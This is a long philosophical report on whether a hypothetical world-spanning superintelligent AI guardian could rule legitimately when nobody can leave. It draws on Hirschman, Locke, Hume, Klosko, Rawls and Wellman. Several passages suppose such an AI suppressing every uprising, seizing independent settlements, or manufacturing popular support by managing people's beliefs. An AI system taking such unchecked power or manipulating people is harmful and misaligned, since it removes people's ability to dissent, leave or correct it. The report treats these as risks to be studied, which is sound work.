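# Exit, voice and consent under a world-spanning AI guardian

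## What a guardian with no outside is, and what exit, voice and loyalty mean

A world-spanning AI guardian is a hypothetical form of rule in which a superintelligent AI, or a world authority that depends on one, protects humanity from catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics and weapons able to end civilisation. A superintelligent AI is a system far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. The people who set up the guardian may have agreed to it, but their descendants did not, and they cannot leave because it operates everywhere people can live.

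Political philosophers call a government legitimate when it has a right to rule, not just the power. One old account traces that right to the consent of the governed. An equally old reply to people who say they never consented is that they stayed when they could have left. That reply fails under a world-spanning guardian because there is nowhere else to go, so the question is whether its rule can still be legitimate. Theories of consent and secession both bear on this question, as does the work of the economist Albert O. Hirschman, who studied what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. Hirschman fled the Nazi takeover of Germany in 1933, at the age of 17, and had to flee again more than once, as his biographer Jeremy Adelman recounts in *Listen Closely*.

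### One agency at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) borrows the set-theory term for a set with one member and applies it to politics. He defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton's powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

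The definition is deliberately broad. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart could all satisfy it. Even a moral code could, if it enforced itself and everyone came to follow it. In this report, a guardian is a singleton that is run by or through a superintelligent AI and whose purpose is to protect humanity from catastrophic risk. That purpose is close to Bostrom's main reason for thinking a singleton might be desirable, which is that a single agency at the top could stop an arms race in weapons that could cause extinction, while many independent powers may be unable to. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, and he counted a decisive lead in AI among the ways it might happen. Others have since developed this idea into the argument that the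 first project to build human-level AI could become a world government.

The definition does not require such an order to be uniform. Bostrom points out that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents who pursue their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its policy. A superintelligent one might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions. He warns against assuming that it would have the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity or a habit of expanding their own powers. So the people who want to leave a guardian may well live in a varied, tolerant and prosperous world, but they lack an outside, meaning any place or political order that people can reach and the guardian does not control.

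A guardian has no outside by definition. Bostrom notes that a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach. Suppose that people could reach any place the guardian does not control. If a political order already exists there, the world has two agencies at the highest level. If the place is empty, settlers could found an order there that the guardian could not stop, so the guardian lacks the first of Bostrom's two powers. In either case the authority is not a singleton, and so it is not a guardian.

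Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe, as long as they are too far apart to affect one another. Nobody on Earth could reach another singleton at that distance, so it would not give them an outside. The definition also leaves open whether any real authority would ever meet it. A world government that could not police its border on Mars would be a near-singleton with a small outside, and arguments about people who cannot leave would apply to it less strongly.

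A guardian may choose not to act in some places, and might leave a valley or a moon alone for centuries. But the people there still live as they do because the guardian lets them. A guardian can therefore grant a great deal of freedom without creating an outside. To create an outside, it would have to give up the power to take that freedom back.

Every state today has an outside, even if reaching it is dangerous or expensive for many citizens. Bostrom lists emigration among several checks on bad government that would not operate in a bad singleton. To understand what people might lose if there were no outside, one needs an account of what the possibility of leaving does for those who stay.

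### From decline to repair

Hirschman (1970) gave that account in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*. According to an article that Kennedy quotes in *Exit, Voice and Reform*, the idea came to Hirschman on a ghastly train journey in Nigeria. He concluded that the railways were getting worse because their most vocal customers were switching to the roads.

Hirschman's model starts from the premise that firms and other organisations are "permanently and randomly subject to decline and decay", however well they are designed (quoted in David Auerbach's *Albert O. Hirschman*). The model also works without this premise, which the founders of a guardian might deny applies to a superintelligence, since it need not tire or take bribes. When Hirschman restated the model in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), he started from members' discontent, and people can be discontented with an institution that works exactly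 as its founders intended. After several generations, this kind of discontent may be more likely than complaints about decline.

Discontented members have two active responses. They can leave, which Hirschman calls exit, as when a customer changes brands or a citizen emigrates. Or they can stay and try to change things through complaint, protest or voting, which he calls voice. The political theorist Brian Barry objected in 1974 that Hirschman had combined two separate decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak. A person can complain while leaving, or respond passively by staying and keeping quiet. Silence is especially important to notice in a population that cannot leave, because from a distance it looks like contentment.

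Exit and voice both send a signal to whoever runs the organisation, but voice carries more information. Roger Lowenstein, writing in the *Wall Street Journal*, gives the example of a diner who sends a clear message by telling the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked. If the diner simply stops coming, the restaurant's owner cannot tell whether the hamburger was the reason. In a follow-up to his book, Hirschman (1974) contrasted the rich detail of voice with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit", and added that exit can fail to send any signal at all. If several suppliers are equally bad and unhappy customers circulate among them, each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them, and none notices that anything is wrong.

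The last step is repair. Managers or rulers who receive the signal may or may not put right what has gone wrong, and two cases in Hirschman's 1978 article show how much their responses can differ. In the late 1950s about 15 of every thousand Irish residents emigrated each year, mostly to Britain. Politicians began to speak of a dying country, emigration became an election issue for the first time, and in 1958 a national plan to develop the economy went through unopposed. Emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman leaves open how much of the fall was due to the plan and how much to Britain's own economic troubles. East Germany was also losing citizens in the 1950s, to West Germany, but its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 instead of trying to make the country more attractive.

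### How exit and voice affect each other

Hirschman argues in the book that when leaving is easy, people who might have complained leave instead, and those who care most about quality tend to be among the first to go. He thought this had happened to the Nigerian railways, and he saw the same danger for state schools whose most demanding parents can pay for private ones. He found the pattern in national politics too. In his articles he cites a study by John MacDonald of rural Italy in the decade before the First World War, which found a high socialist vote and militant labour in provinces with low emigration, and little of either where emigration was high. The American frontier offered a similar escape, and Hirschman suggests in the 1970 book that the habit of moving on may explain the conformism that visitors had noted in Americans since Tocqueville, since people who can always go somewhere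 else have less reason to quarrel with their neighbours.

In societies at the far end of this scale, exit is so easy that no state forms. Hirschman's 1978 article draws on the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's description of the Nambikuara of central Brazil, whose families left a chief they disliked and joined another band. Disputes rarely escalated, but the political process remained limited because people had little need of it.

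An exit that people could use but have not yet used strengthens voice instead, because a ruler has more reason to listen to a complaint from someone who might leave. Montesquieu saw this effect in the bill of exchange, which let merchants move their wealth abroad without a trace. He argued that kings who could no longer seize that wealth at will had to govern more wisely than they might otherwise have intended. Adelman relates a similar account from the Scottish economist James Steuart, in which monarchs learned to listen to bankers once the bankers could move their money.

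Even in a world with many places to go, however, exit mainly protects the people who can leave rather than everyone who is governed. Hirschman observed that in his day the rich often used the threat of moving their capital to block taxes and reforms that would have curbed their privileges.

These two effects oppose each other, and Hirschman offered no formula for the net result. Over the nineteenth century, millions of Europeans left for America, among them many actual and potential radicals. He conjectured that their departure made it safer for governments to extend the vote to those who remained, so emigration may have weakened militant protest while helping to widen participation. In East Germany in 1989, mass flight to the West and growing demonstrations in the cities jointly brought down the regime. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* contrasts this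 with the usual experience of exit and voice as alternatives.

Loyalty, the third term, is an attachment to the organisation that delays exit and so can make voice more likely. Zhang's review of the book treats it as a further deterrent to leaving. Loyal members stay with a faltering organisation for a while because they expect its good decisions to outweigh its bad ones over time. Hirschman's 1978 article names public goods, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, as a major source of loyalty. His examples include a country's record of keeping out of wars and protecting human rights. Loyalty can also come from what people sacrificed to join. Hirschman thought that immigrants to America who had given up a great deal for their new country felt a strong compulsion to be happy there and put off admitting any doubts.

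Adelman considers loyalty the weakest part of the theory, more a default than an active choice, and the weakness is clear under a guardian. Protection from extinction is the kind of public good that Hirschman expected to produce attachment, so a guardian might well inspire loyalty. But people born under it gave up nothing to join, and they can't leave, so there is no exit for loyalty to delay. If everyone stays regardless of how they feel, we can't infer from their staying that they are loyal.

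The model also implies that a ruler who does not want to hear complaints, like a monopolist that prefers an easy life to a better service, has no reason to fear losing the loudest critics and may be glad to see them go. In a passage from his 1970 book that appears in the *Washington Monthly*, Hirschman remarks that those who run a "lazy monopoly" may have an interest in opening a few exits for people whose voice might be uncomfortable. The people who remain are then the ones least able to complain. Kennedy's source quotes him as calling the outcome "an oppression of the weak by the incompetent".

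States have deliberately used exit to reduce dissent. Authoritarian governments have often deported their opponents. In a 1974 article, Hirschman interpreted Fidel Castro's policy of letting disaffected Cubans leave as a way to limit dissent without an all-powerful secret police. From this case he drew a half-serious theorem that a state can control only two of three things: the suppression of exit, the suppression of voice and the amount of repression. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its borders shut and limited repression, and its leaders faced more open dissent than they had planned for.

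A ruler can therefore benefit from providing an exit. A guardian that let its fiercest critics withdraw to a remote territory might be doing so out of generosity or to get rid of them.

### Emigration, secession and internal exit

Hirschman mostly wrote about exit as physical departure. Political exit also takes other forms, and the lack of an outside affects each differently.

In emigration, the familiar form of exit, a person moves to land that another authority governs. The old authority keeps its territory but loses its power over the person.

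In secession, a group withdraws from an authority together with the land it lives on. Hirschman recognised in 1978 that he could stretch his concept of exit to cover groups that detach themselves while staying in the same area, but he set such cases aside. He had explained in 1974 that a state, as a territorial organisation, must by its nature suppress secession but need not suppress the emigration of individual citizens.

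Internal exit means opting out of part of a society's shared life or laws while staying within the authority's reach. The move to the American frontier was somewhat like this, since the settlers left their communities but not their country. The hippies of the 1960s did something similar when they withdrew from the society around them and set up a separate one within it. Hirschman thought their showy withdrawal was closer to voice than the earlier pioneers' departures, because other people took it as an attempt to influence them.

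| Way of leaving | What the leavers do | What the old authority keeps | Under a guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emigration | Move to land that another authority governs | Its territory, but no power over those who left | Impossible, since no such land is within reach |
| Secession | Stay where they are and take the land out of the authority's rule | Neither the land nor power over the people on it | Possible only if the guardian gives up being a singleton |
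| Internal exit | Opt out of some common rules and remain within reach | Power over both the land and the people | Possible wherever the guardian allows it |

Suppose a guardian grants a group its own territory, laws and courts, and keeps only the power to step in if someone there begins to build a weapon able to end civilisation. In the terms used here, this is internal exit rather than secession, even though it would look like a new country on a map, because the inhabitants would still be under an authority they cannot remove.

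### The request of the 200,000

Using a single case makes the arguments easier to compare. Suppose that the world's nations create a guardian by treaty and confirm it in a worldwide vote. Whatever else it governs, it enforces three core prohibitions everywhere: nobody may build a superintelligence without a licence, engineer a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or make weapons able to end civilisation. A hundred and fifty years later, a community of 200,000 people, all born since the vote, asks to leave.

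Nobody in the community voted for the guardian, and nobody in it can emigrate. The guardian's constitution may let them speak and vote, but they are only one in every 40,000 of the world's eight billion people. Their request is ambiguous. They may want their territory to be free of the guardian altogether, including its core prohibitions, which is secession. Or they may accept the three core prohibitions and want to be free only of the rest of its rule, which is internal exit. Whether the guardian has treated them badly matters a great deal in some theories and hardly at all in others.

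There are four main positions on what they are owed. The first is that the guardian has no legitimate authority over the 200,000, because people who were never asked and cannot leave have not consented. The second, held by the guardian's defenders, is that good protection, together with a real say in how it governs, can justify rule that no one can leave. The third, drawn from theories of secession, is that a dissenting group may withdraw with its territory, though the theories differ on the conditions. The fourth is that the guardian should permit exit zones, which are territories or communities exempt from most of its rule but still subject to the core prohibitions that apply everywhere.

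## Position one: without a way out there is no consent

The first position has to answer the old argument that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it.

John Locke (1689), in his *Second Treatise of Government*, started from the premise that only a person's own consent can make them subject to a government. A father's promises bind only the father, so his children are free to choose a government when they come of age. On this view, the worldwide vote that set up the guardian binds the people who agreed to it but nobody born since. Few people explicitly promise to obey, however, so Locke also needed a kind of consent that nearly everyone could have given. He used tacit consent, which is agreement inferred from conduct. In section 119 he claimed that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws, whether they own land there, lodge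 for a week or just travel on the highway.

Two sections later, Locke says that the obligation lasts only as long as such a person enjoys the land. They may sell it and join another commonwealth, or agree with others to begin a new one in any empty part of the world. A guardian removes both options, so residence no longer looks like a choice. Locke also treats the many small kingdoms of early history as evidence that people had always been free to break away, since otherwise there would have been only one universal monarchy.

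Locke thought that no agreement could bind a person's descendants, but he allowed a father to attach conditions to his land, so that a son who wants the estate must accept the government it belongs to. A defender of the guardian might argue that if the founding nations placed all their land under its rule, everyone who later uses any of that land accepts the rule too. But a son can turn down an estate only if he has somewhere else to live. If the condition covers all habitable land, nobody can avoid it, and the founders have bound their descendants after all.

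David Hume attacked the argument from residence in his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He asked whether a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives day to day on small wages is really free to leave his country. He wrote that we might as well claim a man freely accepts a ship captain's authority by staying aboard, even though he was carried on asleep and would drown if he left. The comparison fits people born under a world-spanning guardian better than it fits the peasant, who could at least hope to save up for a passage abroad.

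Hume also thought that staying counts as consent only if people believe they have a choice. He imagined a usurper whose garrisons keep such good order for ten or a dozen years that nobody rebels or even complains. The quiet doesn't show that the people have accepted him. A guardian that could prevent every uprising would produce the same quiet whether its subjects loved it or hated it.

Hume, however, would not have accepted the first position. He called consent the best and most sacred foundation of government, but he thought that hardly any government had ever had it, and that people owe obedience because society could not survive otherwise. The guardian's defenders can make a similar argument for obeying it without consent.

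### When silence counts as agreement

The philosopher A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, gives an everyday example of tacit consent that does bind. The chairman of a company announces that next week's board meeting will take place on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks, so the members have agreed and must turn up on Tuesday. Simmons thinks that silence has this effect only under five conditions:

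1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person is aware of this.
2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

If the chairman asked objectors to signal by cutting off an arm at the elbow, he would violate the last two conditions. If he required a perfect back handspring, he would violate only the fourth. A member who kept quiet because he was nervous about talking to the chairman or afraid of losing a lift to the station would still have consented.

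Residence usually fails the first three conditions, because nobody asks residents whether they consent. A guardian could fix that by writing to everyone on their eighteenth birthday, allowing them a year to object and guaranteeing that nobody would suffer for doing so. But an objection also has to make some difference. When a board member objects, the chairman can no longer claim that everyone agreed to the change. Someone who objects to the guardian and then lives under exactly the same rule as before has done little more than state an opinion. The obvious way to respect a refusal is to let the person leave, but under a world-spanning guardian there is nowhere to go. Exit zones would respect a refusal only in part, since the core prohibitions would still apply there.

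The first position applies even if the guardian governs well. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin noticed that consent in Locke is almost automatic, and concluded that people's obligation to obey must really come from the quality of the government. Simmons disagrees. Suppose someone promises a friend half of a year's income, and also promises to help the same friend commit a murder. Only the promise of money binds. The wickedness of murder explains why the other promise does not, but the obligation to pay still comes from having promised, not from the harmlessness of giving money away. In the same way, good government may be needed for consent to bind, but it can't replace consent.

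Stephen Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, thinks that philosophers gave up on Locke's argument too quickly. Critics usually require consent to be intentional, informed and voluntary. Puryear recalls walking into a port terminal in Barbados past a sign stating that anyone who entered consented to a search. He only wanted to get to the town and did not intend to consent to anything, but he thinks he did consent. He also argues that people need not know that staying counts as consent, if it is reasonable to expect them to know. Finally, he argues that people who are unable to leave can still stay voluntarily, as long as free action is compatible with being unable to do otherwise, which he says most philosophers believe.

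If Puryear is right, the lack of a way out does not by itself show that nobody consents. Someone enjoying a conversation may stay in a room freely even if, unknown to them, the door is locked. Many contented people under a guardian might be in that position, but the 200,000 are not, because they have asked to leave. In Puryear's own example of consent through inaction, a host announces that any guest who stays past ten o'clock agrees to help pay for the cleaning. One guest loses track of the time and still owes the money, but Puryear mentions that nobody forced the guest to stay or stopped them from leaving.

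His argument does narrow the first position. A person under a guardian might be able to give real consent by explicitly saying yes, if they could have said no without penalty and the guardian would have treated that answer as a refusal. But the guardian can't infer consent from the fact that people are still there, since those who would love to leave are still there too.

### Consent or leave

A government could avoid guessing what residence means by making everyone choose. *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation* (Klosko, 1991) examines a proposal called "consent or leave", under which each person must, at 18, either promise to obey the government or emigrate. One objection is that a promise made to avoid exile is coerced. The philosopher Harry Beran, who defended the proposal, answered this objection with two examples.

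In the first case, Green will die of an illness unless a hospital treats him, and the hospital admits only patients who promise to follow its rules. He dislikes the rules and had no say in them. In the second case, Brown is innocent but faces a murder charge, and the court will convict her unless she hires an expensive lawyer. Beran thought that Green must follow the rules and Brown must pay the lawyer's fee, however bad the alternatives were. Each of them is better off for being able to make a binding promise, because it gives them an option they would otherwise lack.

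The hospital case suits the argument of the guardian's defenders well. Humanity is the patient, engineered pandemics and civilisation-ending weapons are the illness, and the guardian offers treatment on the condition that people obey it. If Green's promise binds him even though he would die without the hospital, then the lack of a good alternative to the guardian does not cancel a promise to obey it.

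Klosko agrees that Green and Brown are bound, but he thinks Beran has missed why. Suppose a gunman threatens to shoot Blake unless she promises to bring him $10,000 the next day. This promise also gives her an option she would otherwise lack, but nobody thinks it binds her. The difference is that the gunman created her predicament to get the promise, whereas the hospital did not make Green ill. Klosko tests this by changing the hospital case so that an agent of Hospital X infects Green with a deadly virus that only Hospital X can cure, and Green signs over half his income for life in return for treatment. In this version, Green's promise does not bind him. Klosko holds that a promise binds only if the party receiving it did not create the predicament in order to extract it, a requirement he calls "independence".

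To decide whether one party has created another's predicament, as the independence condition requires, Klosko uses a baseline of the person's situation before the other party did anything to obtain the promise. Blake's baseline is her ordinary life before the hold-up. For a state, the baseline is the situation before it had any dealings with the person, which social contract theorists call the state of nature. Klosko assumes for the sake of argument that the state has no duty to provide its benefits to people who refuse to consent. The state may therefore say that it will stop providing them, since that only returns the person to the baseline, but it may not say that it will expel the person, because exile is a new predicament that the state creates. So a demand to "consent or leave" fails the test, even if the state has treated the person well for years.

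A world-spanning guardian can't let people choose between consenting and leaving, because it has nowhere to send them. It would also struggle to return dissenters to the baseline, because it can't leave 200,000 people unprotected from a pandemic that could kill everyone while still protecting their neighbours.

### The 200,000 in two versions

How the independence condition applies to the 200,000 depends on why there is no outside.

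In one version, the guardian created neither the dangers it protects people from nor the lack of other places to live. Every nation joined the treaty willingly, and a century and a half later Mars is still uninhabitable and no ship can reach anywhere better. If the 200,000 explicitly promised to obey in return for protection, they would be in Green's position and the promise could bind them. But they have made no such promise, and staying does not show that they agree. The guardian is like a captain who discovers in mid-ocean that a passenger was brought aboard asleep. The captain did not force the passenger into this position, but he still does not have the passenger's consent.

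In the other version, people could once have lived elsewhere. Two countries declined to sign the treaty, and the guardian broke up their governments. Forty years later a settlement on Mars declared independence, and the guardian took control of it. As in the first version, the 200,000 have not consented. But if the guardian now offers them protection in exchange for a promise to obey, it resembles Hospital X, because it removed their alternatives. Even an explicit promise might not bind them.

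Klosko's condition concerns predicaments that someone creates in order to secure a promise, so it matters why the guardian closed these places. It might have seized the Mars settlement because people there were engineering a pathogen. Klosko suggests reading the condition broadly, so that it covers actions only loosely connected with the later demand. On that reading, the guardian can't close every alternative for safety and then cite the lack of alternatives as a reason to obey it on everything else. Stopping a pathogen laboratory may help justify the ban on pathogens, but it is hard to see how it could justify a tax or a school curriculum.

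The first version is also unlikely to last. As technology improves, people will eventually be able to live in places they could not reach before, and the guardian must then extend its control to the settlers to remain a guardian. Hume expected ordinary princes to do the same. He wrote that people who left to settle an uninhabited region might dream of recovering their freedom, but would soon find that their prince still claimed them as his subjects. So a guardian that is not responsible for the lack of an outside when it is founded will probably become responsible for it later.

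### No refuge and no rival

Exit can protect people even if it has nothing to do with consent. The law professor Ilya Somin makes this argument in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He opposes world government because people could no longer "vote with their feet" by moving to another country. He thinks voting this way is in important ways better than voting in elections. A single ballot almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to learn about the issues. Someone who emigrates decides which government to live under, and so has good reason to learn about it first.

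Somin also points out that rival societies have helped to end tyrannies. Other countries overthrew Nazi Germany by force, and the example of the West helped to bring down communism in Eastern Europe. A world tyranny would have no rivals and could last much longer. Even a democratic world government would eventually face this danger. If it had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, the risk over a century would be about 63 per cent. Somin gives the figure as 37 per cent, which is roughly the chance that it would remain a democracy (0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times), so the correction strengthens his argument. A guardian might be much more stable than a human government, but with a constant yearly risk a tenth as high, the chance of dictatorship would still reach about 63 per cent over a thousand years.

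Somin concedes that a world government might let people move more freely between its regions than they can between countries today. He doubts that it would, since many governments tolerate barriers to migration within their own borders. Freer movement would give the 200,000 a wider choice of local governments, all under the guardian. Somin also accepts that the risk of a world government might be worth taking if nothing else could prevent a worse disaster. But he thinks agreements among a few major powers can deal with global problems, as the Montreal Protocol of 1987 did with damage to the ozone layer. The founders of a guardian would presumably reply that such agreements can't reliably stop every laboratory in the world.

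Immanuel Kant feared world tyranny in the eighteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), he preferred a federation of free states to a universal monarchy. He thought that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, so a single world ruler would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. John Rawls followed him in the twentieth century, predicting that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife. Of Kant's predictions, collapse may apply least to an AI guardian. A superintelligent AI might govern a whole planet as firmly as a single town, so if it became despotic, its subjects could not count on it collapsing.

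Ulas (2018), in *Institutionalising Kant's political philosophy*, notes that Kant's warnings were about a unitary state, and argues that his principles fit a federal world government with limited powers. Part of his case rests on Kant's view that a country may turn strangers away only if doing so does not destroy them. When a country and a refugee disagree about the danger, someone impartial has to decide, and in a voluntary league the country could withdraw and ignore the ruling. A world authority could therefore make it easier to escape from a cruel local government, but it could not offer anyone asylum from itself, which is the refuge Somin fears losing.

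Michael Walzer's objection to a global state is more about uniformity than tyranny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that some cultures and most orthodox religions can survive only with a degree of separation that such a state would not allow. The objection is weaker against a guardian that leaves most communities alone, though they would still be separate only with its permission.

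### Legitimacy from being chosen

Some governments that give their people little voice may still have a kind of consent. The blog essay *The global competition between exit- and voice-based legitimacy* proposes that states such as Dubai and Singapore draw their legitimacy from people choosing them. It compares them to a brand of cornflakes, which customers choose over other brands without voting for the manufacturer. Accountants from London and building workers from Pakistan similarly chose to move to Dubai, and according to the essay, their choice justifies the Emir in making the rules.

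There are good reasons to hold this view. Hume thought that the truest tacit consent comes from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. The independence condition also supports it, even for a builder whose prospects at home were terrible, because Dubai did not make him poor in order to recruit him. If recruiters lied to him about the job, his consent is much more doubtful. The essay also admits that moving between countries involves huge practical and cultural difficulties. The argument applies less well to people born in Dubai, who never chose to live there.

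Under a guardian, everyone is in the position of the native-born. Nobody arrives from a place it does not govern, and nobody who stays has turned down an offer from another ruler. People may still choose among its cities and regions, and their choices could give the local authorities some legitimacy of the kind Dubai has. But these choices give the guardian itself no such legitimacy, because people have no alternative to it.

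### A difference in kind or in degree?

Someone could object that this argument applies to existing governments too. Hume's peasant could not realistically leave either, and Klosko adds that emigrants today need another country to accept them, may have to give up their careers, and can't take their home, neighbourhood and culture with them. If leaving is too hard for staying to count as consent, then most people alive today have not consented to their governments, and a guardian would make this common situation only slightly worse.

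The premise is right, and it creates a problem for the first position. Anyone who thinks that ordinary states can be legitimate without the consent of most of their citizens needs a reason other than lack of consent to say that a guardian can't be. Denying that ordinary states are legitimate avoids the problem, but few people will want to do that. The guardian differs from an ordinary state only in degree, if at all, when it comes to a single poor citizen's consent.

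For everyone other than the poor citizen, a guardian differs in kind from an ordinary state. Some residents of an ordinary state chose to come, and others could afford to leave but stayed. Their residence is at least some evidence of consent. Under a guardian, there are no such people. The poor citizen also benefits when other people can leave. If Hirschman is right, a peasant who will never emigrate may be better governed because the merchants could.

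Emigration can also become easier. If another country opens its borders or a charity pays for the journey, someone who was trapped last year has a real choice. Nothing like this can help the 200,000, because they have nowhere to go outside the guardian's reach unless it gives up its supremacy.

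## Position two: good protection and a voice can justify rule that no one can leave

The guardian's defenders can admit that the 200,000 never consented and still argue that its rule is legitimate. If ordinary states are legitimate without the consent of most of their citizens, their legitimacy must come from something else, which a guardian might also have. The most likely sources are the protection a government provides and the part its people play in running it.

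### Entered by birth, left by death

In *Justice as Fairness*, John Rawls (2001) developed a theory of justice for a society whose basic institutions people enter only by birth and exit only by death. He knew that people emigrate, but he denied that a right to emigrate makes political authority voluntary in the way that religious freedom makes a church's authority voluntary. A Catholic who loses her faith can stop going to Mass and keep her house, her job and her neighbours, but to escape her government she has to give up all of these, and she will live under another government wherever she goes.

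If Rawls is right, political authority is not based on the freedom to leave. People under a guardian they cannot leave lose a valuable freedom, but the guardian's right to rule may be no weaker than an ordinary state's.

Rawls thought that legitimacy depends on how citizens use power over one another. Laws are always coercive, but in a constitutional democracy the power behind them belongs to all citizens as equals. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he proposes a test for using that power properly, the criterion of reciprocity. People who propose the basic terms of their society must think it at least reasonable for others to accept those terms as free and equal citizens, and "not as dominated or manipulated". It isn't enough for others to understand the reasons, since even Michael Servetus, whom Geneva burned for heresy in 1553, could understand why John Calvin wanted him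 dead. When officials and citizens reason in the way Rawls describes, a law that the majority supports also binds those who voted against it.

For the 200,000, the guardian's core prohibitions probably pass this test, because any community can see why nobody should engineer a pandemic, whatever its religion or way of life. A school curriculum that the guardian imposes because it has worked out the best way to live almost certainly fails. The test concerns what people could reasonably accept, so the fact that the 200,000 reject the guardian does not by itself determine whether its rule passes.

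That also makes the test easy to abuse, since a ruler can always call its critics unreasonable. Rawls saw this danger and distinguished a theory of legitimacy from a theory of how powerful people can satisfy themselves that they are acting properly. He also wanted people to support just institutions out of their own sense of justice, which they develop by growing up under those institutions, and thought that effective persuasion or punishment was not enough. Even 150 years of popular support for a guardian counts for little if a superintelligence produced it by managing what people believe.

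Rawls made his assumption about one society among many. He feared world government and thought that liberal and decent peoples should let their members emigrate, so he can't be counted as a supporter of the guardian, even if his argument helps the case for it. The philosopher David Schmidtz objects to the assumption in a passage in the Acton Institute's *The Least Advantaged and Closed Society*. He claims that the worst-off have always done better in societies where people are free to move in search of opportunity, so freedom of movement should be fundamental in any theory meant to benefit them. If he is right about the history, people under a guardian have reason to worry about how it will treat the poor, but it could still have a right to rule.

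Daniel Sharp (2023), in *The Right to Emigrate*, agrees with Rawls that authority doesn't rest on consent through residence, but thinks exit matters for another reason. If Canada justly annexed the United States and then banned emigration, Canadians could move around far more territory than before, yet the ban would still seem to wrong them in one respect as much as it would have in the smaller Canada. Sharp thinks part of the explanation is equality. People have a complaint against living as others' inferiors. The usual remedy is to make the relationship equal, but a right to leave also helps because it makes inequality easier to escape. A guardian would be like the enlarged Canada, except that its rule would cover every habitable place. Its defenders can't offer escape, so they have to offer more political equality than an ordinary state would need.

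### A duty that needs no promise

If consent does not give people a duty to obey, something else must. The puzzle, as Simon Cushing describes it in *Rawls and "Duty-Based" Accounts of Political Obligation*, is how people who are naturally free and equal can come to have obligations to institutions that give some people more political authority than others. Rawls answered in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people have a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions. He called it natural because, like the duty not to be cruel, it holds whether or not anyone has promised anything.

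On this view, if the guardian is just, the 200,000 born after the worldwide vote owe it support for the same reason the founders did. A standard difficulty for the theory is explaining why a Dane should support Denmark in particular and not an equally just country elsewhere. This difficulty doesn't arise under a guardian, because there is only one authority at the top to support.

The duty applies only to just institutions, however, so it can't be used to show that the guardian is just. It is also unclear how much the duty can require. George Klosko (2003), in *Samaritanism and Political Obligation*, points out that Rawls limited most natural duties by how great a burden they impose. People must help others in need, for example, but only if they can do so without excessive risk or loss. Rawls put a similar limit on the duty to help set up just institutions, but not explicitly on the duty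 to comply with existing ones. Klosko thinks this difference needs an explanation. It would have the odd result that a guardian's founders could have refused to help create it if the burden on them was too great, while their descendants would have to obey it however great the burden.

### Rescue without permission

In *Samaritanism and the Duty to Obey the Law*, Christopher Heath Wellman recalls a bumper sticker from his childhood that read "Taxation is slavery!" He finds the comparison surprisingly hard to dismiss, because states and slave owners both coerce people without their consent. He rejects some popular ways of telling them apart. A government can't justify coercion just by benefiting people, any more than an investment company could take over someone's savings because it would manage them well. People's happiness with the arrangement isn't enough either, since slavery would be wrong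 even if the slaves were content. A guardian therefore couldn't justify its rule by showing that people are prosperous and content.

Wellman's own defence of the state has three premises. States provide vital benefits, nobody could have those benefits without a state, and states can provide them without imposing unreasonable burdens on the people they coerce. He thinks life without a state would be dangerous even if most people were decent. They would disagree about the details of property and have no common rules to settle their disputes. A few criminals would make everyone else defensive. Victims would punish the wrong person or punish too harshly, and the families of those they punished would retaliate.

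The argument depends on the danger to other people. Klosko recounts an example from one of Wellman's earlier articles, in which Beth has a heart attack while walking with Alice. The only way to save her is to take Carolyn's unlocked car and drive to the hospital. Alice may take it without asking, because Beth's life outweighs Carolyn's right to control her car. In a second example, several people each own part of a bus, and a group in danger needs the whole bus to escape. A mechanic may take the parts and assemble the bus. Wellman thinks a state does something similar when it makes everyone obey the law.

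Wellman's argument therefore applies even to people who would rather do without the state. The blog post *Political & Legal Obligation* (2009) quotes a passage in which he argues that a state may coerce him even if he gains nothing and would prefer the state of nature, because it cannot rescue anyone unless it coerces everyone in its territory.

The strongest reply to the 200,000 is that enforcing the ban on them protects everyone else. They may say that they are willing to take their chances with engineered pandemics, and perhaps they have the right to risk their own lives, but a pathogen that escapes from their territory could kill people everywhere who have not agreed to the risk. The guardian doesn't need a promise from them, so it can also avoid much of the trouble over promises that people make because they have no alternative.

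Wellman's rescue argument also limits the guardian, because it justifies coercion only where the rescue requires it. That covers the core prohibitions and probably a tax to pay for enforcing them, but not a common school curriculum. If the 200,000 accept the prohibitions and want to be free of everything else, the argument gives the guardian little reason to refuse.

The duty to rescue is also limited by how much sacrifice it requires. Someone must rescue a drowning child even if it ruins expensive shoes, but Klosko observes that few people think anyone must run into a burning building that may collapse. The sacrifices in Wellman's examples are small, since Alice returns the car with a note of apology and the bus parts are useless on their own. Real states, however, demand heavy taxes and sometimes military service. Wellman replies that the burdens of citizenship are small compared with its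 benefits, just as a seat on the bus is worth more than a spare part. Klosko objects that this reply justifies coercing people by the benefit to them, a justification Wellman had already rejected.

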